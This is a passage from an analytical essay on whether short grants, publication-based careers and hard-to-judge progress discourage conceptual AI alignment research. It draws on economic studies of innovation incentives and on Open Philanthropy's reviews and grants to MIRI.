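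The funder might be less likely to renew a grant after two years without results than after one. But even if it renewed only half of such grants, the project would survive more often than under one-year grants. The advantage disappears only if the chance of renewal falls to about 34%.

The researcher will also compare the long project with the alternatives. Suppose a year that ends in a paper leads to renewal 95% of the time. Under one-year grants, switching from the four-year project to a series of short ones raises the chance of being paid throughout from 34% to 86%. Under two-year grants, the same switch raises it from 70% to 95%, so the incentive to switch is about half as large.

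A funder reviewing Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction at the end of 2014, more than a year before the breakthrough, would have seen a year without results.

### The theory of rewarding early failure

Economists call the repetition of a method that is known to work exploitation, and the trial of a new method that may well fail exploration. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, analysed the choice between them in a model with two periods. In each period a person can use the conventional method, which succeeds with a known probability $p_1$, or a new method, whose probability of success $p_2$ nobody knows. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the old one. A sensible explorer tries it, keeps it after a success and returns to the old method after a failure. This beats using the old method throughout, or at least equals it, if

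$$E[p_2]\ \ge\ p_1-\frac{p_1\,(E[p_2\mid S]-p_1)}{1+(E[p_2\mid S]-p_1)}$$

where $E[p_2]$ is the initial estimate for the new method and $E[p_2\mid S]$ is the estimate after one success. For illustration, let the old method work half the time, and let one success raise the estimate for the new one to 80%. The new method is then worth trying if its initial chance is at least 38%. With only one period it would need 50%, because the person would have no time to use what they had learned. With more than two periods, Manso notes, people should accept even worse odds at the start.

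If anyone who fails in the first period loses their funding, whichever method they used, the minimum chance rises from 38% to 42% with the same numbers. Exploration becomes less attractive because an explorer is more likely to fail in the first period and so lose funding for the second.

Manso's full model adds an employer who has to keep the person from doing nothing. The best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, pays for long-term success, and requires a long commitment and prompt feedback. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people towards conventional methods, and Manso found that either effect can be stronger. A funder who cannot tell whether a researcher is idle or working on a hard problem may therefore have a reason to keep grants short.

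Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. At the start, a letter from the previous manager described a decent recipe for the business district. A more profitable recipe existed for the school district, but finding it meant changing the location and several ingredients at once. Of the people paid half of their profits from all 20 rounds, 40% ended in the school district, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage. Among those paid half of their profits from only the last ten rounds, so that early losses did not reduce their pay, the figure was 80%.

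Ederer and Manso then added to this last scheme a threat to end the experiment early for anyone whose profits in the first ten rounds fell below a threshold. Only 45% of this group found the best location. A payment to those who had to stop early brought the figure back up to 65%.

The threat resembles a review halfway through a long project, and it removed most of the benefit of tolerating failure. The stakes were small, though, with sessions of about an hour and average earnings of $24. The fixed-wage group, which had security but no reward at the end, also explored a good deal but less systematically. Only 55% of them kept careful notes, compared with 82% of the people who had security and knew that the later rounds would pay.

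### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best-known evidence from working scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009, revised 2011). It compared investigators supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research, with scientists who depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder.

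HHMI usually appointed people for five years, chose "people, not projects", and let them change direction freely. It was lenient at the first review, declining to renew 15.5% of investigators, compared with 28.3% of the rest at the second. The number of papers they had published made much difference to renewal only at the second review. Anyone it dropped received two more years of funding while they looked for support elsewhere. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, paid for a specific project, and Azoulay and colleagues describe its renewals as unforgiving of failure.

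They compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They dropped people in either group who had no good counterpart in the other, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. Then they gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators and compared how each group's output changed over time.

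By this method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% of all life-science papers by 97%. HHMI investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increases in both successes and failures fit the theory, since people who take larger risks should have more of each.

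The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and the HHMI group pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared them at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit from HHMI's more patient funding.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grant length. HHMI also gave more money, more freedom and better feedback, and per dollar its investigators published no more papers than the comparison group. The difference in length may have been small, too. Azoulay and colleagues treat three years as typical for an R01, but 15% of the HHMI group also started with three-year terms. According to *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, 80% of new R01 grants in 2015 ran for four or five years. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that HHMI's judges picked people who were about to do bolder work anyway. The blog Nintil calls the size of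 the effect "perhaps too good to be true".

The paper's introduction describes how Mario Capecchi used an ordinary NIH grant for a long, risky project. In 1980 he applied with three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it. It worked within four years, the NIH renewed the grant, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi wrote that without strong data in time his funding would have ended abruptly. His story shows that a determined researcher can go against a grant's incentives, but a researcher who did the same and failed would be much less likely to appear in a paper's introduction.

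### What professors say they would do

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used hypothetical grants to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities and analyzed the answers of 4,175. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a random length, between two and ten years. The professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five that included riskier projects, faster work and new directions.

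Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but only tenured professors became more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's design by a realistic 15% to 30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

Professors also valued extra money far more than extra time. Myers and Tham asked how much smaller a longer grant could be before professors found a shorter one equally attractive. On average, they would give up about $57,000 for each extra year, or 7% of a grant worth about $780,000.

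On this evidence, a longer grant would change little about how its recipient works, but the professors' situation differs from that of independent alignment researchers. The professors earned about $157,000 a year, of which only about $25,000 came from grants, so they would keep most of their income if they lost a grant. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure may ignore the length of a grant because their university will judge them before it ends. Independent researchers have no university judging them, so the funder's decision on renewal is the main judgement they face. Equipment also matters less to independent researchers, and Myers and Tham found the strongest preference for money in fields where research depends most on expensive inputs.

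They conclude more broadly that a grant's design mainly affects who applies. This may be the more serious problem for conceptual research. People who need a predictable income may never apply for a six-month stipend, so a count of researchers who switched to shorter projects would miss them.

### How far the results carry over

The evidence from biomedicine supports the general idea better than it supports any particular number. HHMI chose scientists who were tenured or on the tenure track, and a third of them later joined the National Academy of Sciences. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for less exceptional people. They also doubt that HHMI could easily extend its detailed feedback to more scientists, because it takes up the time of eminent researchers. In conceptual alignment, few people are qualified to give such feedback, and most of them are colleagues or rivals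 of the person under review.

Azoulay and colleagues measured success by counting citations in a large field with established journals. That measure doesn't carry over to agent foundations, where many results appear as forum posts.

Some differences between biology and alignment theory strengthen the case for long grants. A biologist who loses a grant may have to shrink a laboratory, but an independent theorist may have to leave the field. Theorists also cost less to fund. An R01 averaged $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007, while the Long-Term Future Fund estimates about $100,000 for a full year of one person's work. At those rates, funding a theorist for four years would cost less than half as much as an average R01 over the same period, even before adjusting for inflation.

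### How long alignment grants last

In their payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, record 141 grants worth $5.4 million, an average of about $38,000 each. They describe a few in detail, and none of those with a stated length ran for more than a year.

The fund has occasionally made longer grants. The ARM Fund, which the same grantmakers launched to work only on catastrophic risks from AI, lists two years of funding for surveys on AI governance among their past awards. Open Philanthropy's grants to institutions were even longer. The table compares some of these awards.

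| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith, research on language models | Long-Term Future Fund | $40,000 a time | 6 months, repeated for two years |
| Gabriel Mukobi, master's degree | Long-Term Future Fund | $40,680 | 9 months |
| Robert Miles, videos on AI safety | Long-Term Future Fund | $121,575 | 1 year |
| Noemi Dreksler, surveys | Long-Term Future Fund | $231,608 | 2 years |
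| MIRI (2017) | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million | 3 years |
| Future of Humanity Institute (2018) | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3 million | 3 years |
| Global Priorities Institute (2021) | Open Philanthropy | $3.3 million | 4 years |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (2021) | Open Philanthropy | $11 million | 5 years |

None of the individuals in the table was doing conceptual alignment research. For theorists, grant amounts are easier to find than grant lengths. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists $35,000 for John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. At $100,000 a year, this would pay for about four months, although he may have lived on less. In another round, the fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for her mathematical theory of agents, which would pay for about a year at the same rate.

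The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder to classify, but it has run a separate round for each year from 2024 to 2026, so a group that depends on it probably has to reapply annually. Abram Demski has raised funding for one or two years at a time.

Institutions therefore had secure funding for three to five years, while individuals usually had it for a year or less. The long grants did not keep conceptual research going at the institutions. MIRI ended its agent foundations team while it had ample reserves, and FHI closed with money it could not spend. Short grants better explain what happened afterwards, when the work passed to people who had to raise their own salaries.

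Smith's case shows that a researcher can string short grants together. The fund supported him for two years through six-month grants, and he and his colleagues then produced a well-regarded method for finding interpretable features inside language models. But that kind of work yields results along the way. He needed three renewals, as in the four-year example, and a theorist in the middle of a proof would have had less to show at each one.

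### Why a funder might keep grants short

The Long-Term Future Fund had little room to promise more. Its managers wrote in their *April 2023* (2023) grant report that they had been spending about $1 million a month and had $992,871 left at the start of July. They had also raised the standard for applications. By their own ratings, the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants they made in 2022. A researcher funded in 2022 could have been rejected a year later without doing anything worse. Zhang and colleagues report that the standard rose further until about September 2023, then fell back to its early 2023 level once more donations arrived.

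The four-year example, in which the funder's patience never changes, leaves out this kind of risk. A longer grant protects a researcher from changes in the funder's finances as well as from impatient reviewers.

Short grants also let a funder try more people. The Long-Term Future Fund made 141 grants with the $5.4 million it paid out in those eleven months. At $100,000 a year, the same money could have supported about 13 researchers for four years each. Funding so few people would be a mistake if most newcomers turn out to be unsuited to the work and a funder can find out within a year. The advantage of short grants is smaller in conceptual research, where a first year often doesn't show who will succeed, but a year is still long enough to notice that someone isn't working or doesn't understand the problem.

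### FHI's advice

In his final report on FHI, Anders Sandberg draws on nearly two decades there to recommend long-term funding for institutes and short contracts for individuals. He writes that long-term money with few restrictions on its subject is worth more than a large sum. He also defends giving researchers contracts of only two or three years. Oxford found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so a short contract was the institute's only way to part with people who did not fit. Short contracts also let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates, and Sandberg adds that they tended to select people who loved the work over those who mainly wanted a career.

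By his rough estimate, FHI offered extensions to about 30% of the people it hired. Someone with a two-year contract and a four-year project would need one extension, so the project would have about a 30% chance of being funded to the end. That is slightly lower than under the one-year grants in the example, and far lower than at HHMI, which gave most people five years before reviewing their work.

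The comparison makes FHI look harsher than it probably was. The 30% covers everyone, including people the institute had hired as a gamble, and a strong theorist could expect much better odds. The people who decided had also worked alongside the researcher for two years, in an institute that held few meetings except to discuss ideas. They could judge half-finished work from conversation, whereas a distant grantmaker has to rely mostly on an application. FHI could therefore use short contracts to judge the person more than the output. But this required the institute to be able to extend the contracts of people who passed, and from 2020 the faculty's hiring freeze largely prevented that.

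## Do publication-based careers draw researchers away?

Researchers who cannot support themselves on successive grants need jobs, and research employers judge applicants partly by their publications. A four-year project with no results until the end leaves a gap in that record. A researcher who will be looking for a job in the third year therefore has a reason to choose another project, even if nobody advises against the long one.

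### What employers look for

Applicants for a doctorate usually have few papers or none, so admission depends heavily on finding a professor who wants to supervise their subject. Until recently, this was hard in alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics used to dismiss the subject as "very fringe". AI safety has since become popular in computer science departments, and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, says academia has no shortage of students.

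Agent foundations still fits badly into any department. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says he wants to understand something in the real world, as scientists do, but works almost entirely with mathematics. He adds that it is not yet clear which mathematical objects are the right ones, and he thinks the mismatch is one reason many people don't "get" the work. A mathematics department would expect well-defined objects, and a science department experiments.

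Papers matter most after the doctorate. Postdoctoral posts commonly last two or three years, so postdocs apply for their next job with only a year or two of new work to show. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) notes that hiring institutions and funders increasingly rely on publication statistics because these are easy to obtain. Committees also tend to judge by the standards of their own discipline, as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

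AI safety training programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp last only a few months. People with no publications can enter the field through them, but participants who finish with work to show will find their next application easier.

In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, Kidd reported on 31 interviews that MATS held in early 2024 with senior researchers, funders and heads of organisations. MATS sorted researchers into Connectors, who create new research agendas, Iterators, who are strong experimentalists and develop existing agendas, and Amplifiers, who excel at managing and communicating. MATS found that the safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wanted Iterators most, as did safety organisations with fewer than ten staff. According to the report, the companies had a backlog of experiments and needed experienced people to clear it.

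MATS held another 23 interviews at the end of 2025, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It reports that employers still strongly preferred Iterators, and that they expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. This could eventually help theorists. For now, someone who has spent three years on definitions and proofs lacks the experience that most of these employers want, however good their papers are.

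### How many papers a student can expect

Nobody seems to have counted the papers of machine learning students and alignment theory students over the same years. The closest figures are for professors. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took ten years of papers from a database of leading computer science conferences and divided the number in each area by the number of professors working there, counting a professor active in three areas as a third of a person in each. In AI, the annual number of papers per professor doubled over the decade to more than 4.5, over twice the figure in other areas of computer science, including theory.

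Students write many of these papers. If a professor has five doctoral students and the group publishes 4.5 papers a year, each led by a different student, then a student leads about one a year, or four or five during a five-year doctorate. A student who followed the timetable of logical induction would have a few minor papers in the first three years, then one major paper. Their total might be only slightly lower, but an application in the third year would look much weaker.

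The rise per professor might suggest that everyone in the field now has to work twice as fast. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, found otherwise. They analysed computer science papers from 2010 to 2025 and divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so that

$$P = A \times Q, \qquad Q = \frac{W}{\bar{n}}$$

where $P$ is the number of papers in a year, $A$ is the number of people who published, and $Q$ is the average credit per person. $W$ is the average number of papers on which a person's name appears, and $\bar{n}$ is the average number of authors per paper. Almost all the growth in $P$ came from $A$, and $Q$ hardly changed. The two findings are compatible, because a professor's output can double if the professor's group doubles in size.

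The second equation shows why publication lists can still grow. If the average paper goes from three authors to six and $Q$ stays the same, $W$ must double, so each person has twice as many papers on their CV without having done more work. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found this pattern among early-career researchers, whose publication lists grew while their share of the credit stayed nearly stable. A theorist who works alone or with one colleague benefits little from this and will look less productive to a committee that counts titles.

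Dividing credit among coauthors doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues place anyone with less than a quarter of a paper in a year in their low-output tier. *Logical Induction* had five authors, so if it had been their only paper of 2016, each would have been credited with a fifth of a paper and placed in that tier in the year they finished it. Li and colleagues also found that the gaps between researchers were widening, even among people who had published similar numbers of papers a few years earlier.

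### How citations reward unusual work

One very good paper might make up for several missing ones if readers rewarded it enough. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans tested this in biomedical chemistry, in a study released as a preprint in 2013 and as a journal article in 2015. In the preprint, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, they used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that had appeared in the same article. They sorted papers by what each one added to the network. A "jump" paper introduced a new chemical, a "new" paper linked known chemicals for the first time, and a "repeat" paper studied only known links.

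Repeat papers received 8.38 citations on average, new ones 11.00 and jumps 12.90. Foster and colleagues could not see projects that failed, so they calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to receive as many citations on average as a repeat. A jump would have to succeed 65% as often as a repeat (8.38 ÷ 12.90), and a new project 76% as often. If 90% of repeat projects led to a paper, for example, 58% of jumps would have to. They thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed that often, and concluded that a scientist who wants as many citations as possible should probably choose repeat projects.

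Of all the links between chemicals in papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% repeated known ones and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, although the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. Scientists still took more risks than citations alone would justify. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had taken more risks than the typical author, so Foster and colleagues suggested that the hope of exceptional recognition explains the extra risk-taking.

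The study doesn't show that career pressure caused the caution. Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific research at Stanford and was not involved, told Inside Science that it was observational and that scientists may have had other good reasons to choose safer experiments. Evans, a coauthor, does blame institutions. He suggested rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding researchers independently of their projects so that they can spread the risk, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*.

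Some caution among researchers may be unavoidable. Research Information's *Why do researchers often prefer safe over risky projects?* describes a mathematical model in which any reward scheme that motivates scientists to work hard also discourages them from taking risks. In the model, scientists set their own rewards and find effort burdensome, so they settle on a more conservative scheme than would be best for science. Manso describes a similar tension in contracts, where the threat of dismissal prevents idleness but discourages exploration.

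### Recognition that comes too late

To examine how long recognition takes, Wang and colleagues analysed 661,643 research articles from 2001, across all disciplines. They measured novelty by the journals each article cited. A pair of journals counted as new if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both, and it had more weight if the two journals had little in common. One example is a paper that discovered how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on genes. It cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 pairs were new. Only 11% of all articles had any new pair. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

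Over 15 years, the odds that a highly novel article would be among the 1% most cited in its field were 57% higher than for a comparable article with no new pairs. Its odds of landing in the least cited tenth, as opposed to the middle 80%, were also 15% higher than for an article with no new pairs. But when Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel articles were less likely to be among the most cited, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth year. They also came out in journals with impact factors about 17% lower. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of recent citations to its articles.)

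The delay was longest within the articles' own fields. For the first seven years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their field. Later they were as likely as others, but never more so, and their eventual success came from citations in other fields. Hiring committees usually consist of people from the applicant's own field. Seven years is longer than a postdoctoral contract and about as long as many American assistant professors have before their university decides whether to grant them tenure, a permanent post.

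The benefit to any one person is also small. By definition, about one article in a hundred reaches the top 1%, so 57% higher odds raise the chance to roughly 1.6%. A field gains when many people take this risk, but someone who needs a job in three years has little reason to.

Neither study covers work like agent foundations directly. The novelty measure would give a new proof a score of zero if it cited only journals that are often cited together, and the chemical network is specific to biomedicine. Both samples also include only published papers. Theorists more often face several years without papers, and lower-impact journals and slow citations are fairly mild penalties by comparison.

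### The pull of experimental work

Experimental research attracts people with pay as well as papers. Abram Demski budgeted his own salary at 60% of the rate he thought he could get elsewhere, so a full-time job might have paid him about $208,000. He would also have had employer health insurance and no fundraising to do.

Researchers who test AI systems can also find colleagues more easily, because the organisations doing this work have many times more staff than agent foundations has researchers. The testers learn within days or weeks whether an idea works. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo dates the field's shift to a more pragmatic, empirical approach to around the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Capable models have since become much easier to obtain, so newcomers have something to test from their first day.

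In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, the independent researcher behind the natural abstractions programme, imagines how this might happen to two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why it is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their claims. He gets some simple but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

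The field in this story can drift toward easy problems even if no one prefers them, because people who choose them stay and people who choose hard ones leave or run out of money. Wentworth thinks individuals also avoid hard problems without noticing. A third character, Carol, briefly wonders how to solve Alice's problem without trusting the sensors at all, can't see where to start, and goes back to something easier. Johannes Mayer's objection to AFFINE's seminar described much the same behaviour.

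Alice and Bob are fictional, and Wentworth gives no figures for how many participants resemble them. He says he is guessing at other researchers' motives. He also blames recruitment from university effective altruism clubs, because he believes hard alignment problems need roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. One reviewer replied that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found his description of how people avoid hard problems insightful, but thought people can also do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity.

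Few people have published accounts of their own move from theory to experiments, and those who have tend to say they changed their minds about the research. One reader of Wentworth's post wrote that they had stayed in agent foundations longer than they should have because they enjoyed it and running experiments involves more drudgery. An early contributor to the field, commenting in *What just happened*, still loved the work but called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy and saw little connection to the AI systems now in development. Pay and publications may draw people towards experiments, but these two accounts suggest that enjoyment keeps some people in theoretical work.

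### Researchers outside the system

Conceptual work can do well in journals if it belongs to an established discipline, as the Global Priorities Institute's philosophy did. Philosophers don't expect experiments, and decision theorists could already recognise Elliott Thornley's question about the preferences of an agent that people can shut down. A philosopher can pursue such a question while building an academic career. Publication-based careers put more pressure on work that no discipline recognises, such as a theory of agents in which the basic objects are still undecided.

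Many agent foundations researchers never depended on academic jobs. MIRI, which kept most of its results private from 2018, paid its researchers without requiring publications, and publication records don't seem to have influenced its decision to end its agent foundations team. Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have continued with theory since then, although at least Demski gave up a lot of potential income to do it. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree and has worked independently. People this committed are unlikely to give up a problem because it might hurt their chances of an academic job.

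The timing doesn't fit a simple explanation based on publication incentives either. Universities judged people by their papers long before 2020, and in computer science the average credit per author has hardly changed since 2010. But jobs in experimental safety have multiplied since about 2020, so new researchers who want to work on alignment now have well-paid alternatives to theory that barely existed before.

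The pressure therefore probably affects people most between their first training programme and their first secure job. They have little money and no reputation to protect them, and they can still switch easily. Even the participants in AFFINE's 2026 seminar at first expected the organisers to judge them on output. A tenured professor, by contrast, has the security to take on a long project, as Myers and Tham's survey also suggests.

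A newcomer who chooses experiments at this stage is never counted as leaving theory. Career incentives can therefore explain little of the fall in the number of agent foundations researchers, which was mostly due to MIRI's decision. They may explain more about why the group didn't grow with the rest of the field. Testing this would require asking several years of programme participants which problems they wanted to work on when they arrived and what they were doing two or three years later.

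## Do funders turn the work down because its progress is hard to see?

A theorist who forgoes publications and well-paid experimental jobs still needs funding through years without visible results, and the funder has to decide whether those years are a sign of poor work. Suppose that 30% of the groups applying to a funder are good, and that a good group produces a visible result in 15% of years and a poor group in 5%. Nobody has measured the real rates, but both are set low here because theory yields few visible results even when it goes well.

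A poor group has a blank year 95% of the time and a good group 85% of the time. Each blank year therefore multiplies the odds that a group is good by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. After $n$ blank years in a row,

$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})}=\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\left(\frac{0.85}{0.95}\right)^{n}$$

After five years without results, the chance that the group is good has fallen from 30% to about 20%. If good groups show results no more often than poor ones, the last fraction equals 1 and the chance stays at 30% however long the funder waits. The table compares both cases with a field where results come easily, such as experiments on existing models. In that field, good groups are assumed to show results in 60% of years and poor groups in 20%.

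| Blank years in a row | Theory (15% against 5%) | Theory, if good and poor groups look the same | Experiments (60% against 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | 18% |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| 10 | 12% | 30% | below 1% |

Two years without results are stronger evidence against an experimental group than ten years are against a theory group, even though good groups produce results three times as often as poor ones in both fields. A funder who has learned from experimental grants when to worry about a lack of results will therefore give up on theorists much too early.

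A patient funder also keeps paying for poor groups. A funder who dropped every group that went five years without visible progress would lose 77% of the poor groups and 44% of the good ones, and about half of the remaining groups would be good. That might be worthwhile if many other good groups were waiting for funding, but agent foundations has so few researchers that hardly anyone could replace those the funder dropped.

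Silence should count heavily against a group if good groups in its field rarely go quiet, or if the group said it would have a result by then. It should count for very little if the group keeps its work private, as MIRI did from 2018, because good and poor secretive groups look the same from outside. But secrecy also keeps good results from reaching the funder. In the example, a single visible result in the first year would raise the chance from 30% to 56%.

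A funder who doesn't want to wait for rare results can ask a competent person to read the unfinished work. Suppose such a reader gives a favourable report on 60% of good groups and 30% of poor ones. After five years without results, a favourable report would raise the chance that the group is good from 20% to 33%, slightly above what it was before those five years, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 12%. The funder can learn more from a reader who isn't very reliable than from several years of waiting.

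### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy tried to get this kind of reading when it reviewed MIRI in 2016. Its four internal reviewers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The eight external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and he and his colleagues then met the four internal reviewers for a whole day.

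Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work but favoured work by newer staff, to see what another hire might contribute. This preference may have made MIRI look weaker. A MIRI employee later complained that the funder had left out the only paper written for academic readers. The strongest result, logical induction, was still unpublished and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

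Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The funder had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year.

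Open Philanthropy paid that much partly because it was unsure of its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most research would, so a mistaken refusal could do a lot of harm. It meant part of the grant as thanks to MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. It thought it could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that it felt would accurately signal its attitude.

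Reviewers can be impressed by a result and still doubt its relevance. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool that lets proof-checking software reason about proofs in its own logical system, up to a chosen depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer of their paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One internal reviewer thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual for safety because they didn't expect AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems. The other internal reviewer thought it was about as promising as other safety proposals they had seen.

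Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares gave a 60% chance that an external reviewer would be lukewarm about the first paper leading to logical induction, and a 20% chance of a good review. For the second paper, he put the chance of a good review at 8%. MIRI thought the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

If that is right, a funder learns nothing from an unfavourable review, as in the middle column of the table. But a funder would then learn nothing from a favourable review either, because reviewers who are as likely to be unimpressed by good work as by poor work are also as likely to be impressed by either. MIRI could dismiss these reviewers, who had little time to learn the subject, and still accept the judgement of someone better informed without contradicting itself.

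A commenter in a later discussion thought the verdict also reflected a disagreement about whether MIRI was building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or not building anything useful. The commenter tended to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, but thought Open Philanthropy suspected that when researchers can't clearly explain the value of their work, it may not have much. That suspicion is reasonable only if good theorists usually explain their work better than poor ones. They probably do, but the difference may be small for work whose basic definitions are still changing.

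### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI after two or three years unless it saw a stronger, more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning programme, or some other new benefit. It made its next grant to MIRI a year later, and by 2020 its general support had reached $14.6 million.

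| Award | Amount | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Strong reservations about the research, but an uncertain assessment |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive outside review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including a later addition | 2 years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |

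Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to MIRI largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. It said the reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had never found anyone as well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

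The two later awards are harder to explain as rewards for visible progress, because MIRI had by then stopped publishing most of its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes the pros and cons as similar to those in its earlier reports, and says a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, the largest MIRI had ever received. So the lack of public results didn't stop Open Philanthropy from making its largest grant to MIRI, even though it had earlier found MIRI's work hard to assess. It may have learned about the unpublished work privately, or the committee may have valued MIRI for other reasons.

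In 2017, Dewey put the chance that the core of MIRI's agenda, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10%. He still wanted it to get some support, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for gathering evidence and giving other researchers a chance to come across the work. In the example, a funder willing to back a group with a 10% chance of being good could wait through twelve blank years.

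Dewey also favoured other research because he expected most of the value of technical grants at the time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. Agent foundations had won few advocates among AI researchers, so it did less to enlarge the field. This reason had little to do with how visible the work's progress was or how likely it was to succeed.

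### Calls for proposals in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical work in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and more if enough of the applications were good. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas, including theoretical approaches to alignment. A star marks the funder's favourites, and a dagger marks topics for which it would set a high bar. The funder also expected to support some research outside these areas, but said it would give priority to applications within them.

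Theorists could therefore apply, though most of the call was about other things. One commenter regretted that little of it concerned building AI systems that do what their developers intend. Only one area seemed directly relevant to the commenter, who expected little to come of the area on new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. A researcher working on the tiling problem would probably have had to apply under the moonshots heading or as an exception to the list.

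At the $144,000 a year that Abram Demski requested for himself, all eight full-time researchers in McAleese's count of agent foundations would cost about $1.15 million a year. That is less than 3% of the call, so the size of the budget can't have been the obstacle. If few of these researchers got money from the call, either they didn't apply or the funder preferred other projects.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, welcomed both conceptual and empirical research but did not cover technical alignment. The funder's technical team continued to consider unsolicited proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements with that team, lists possible tasks that include handling these proposals, drafting part of a future call, and looking for neglected work to pitch to potential grantees. Such pitches could help theorists, since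 their work wouldn't have to match an existing list of topics.

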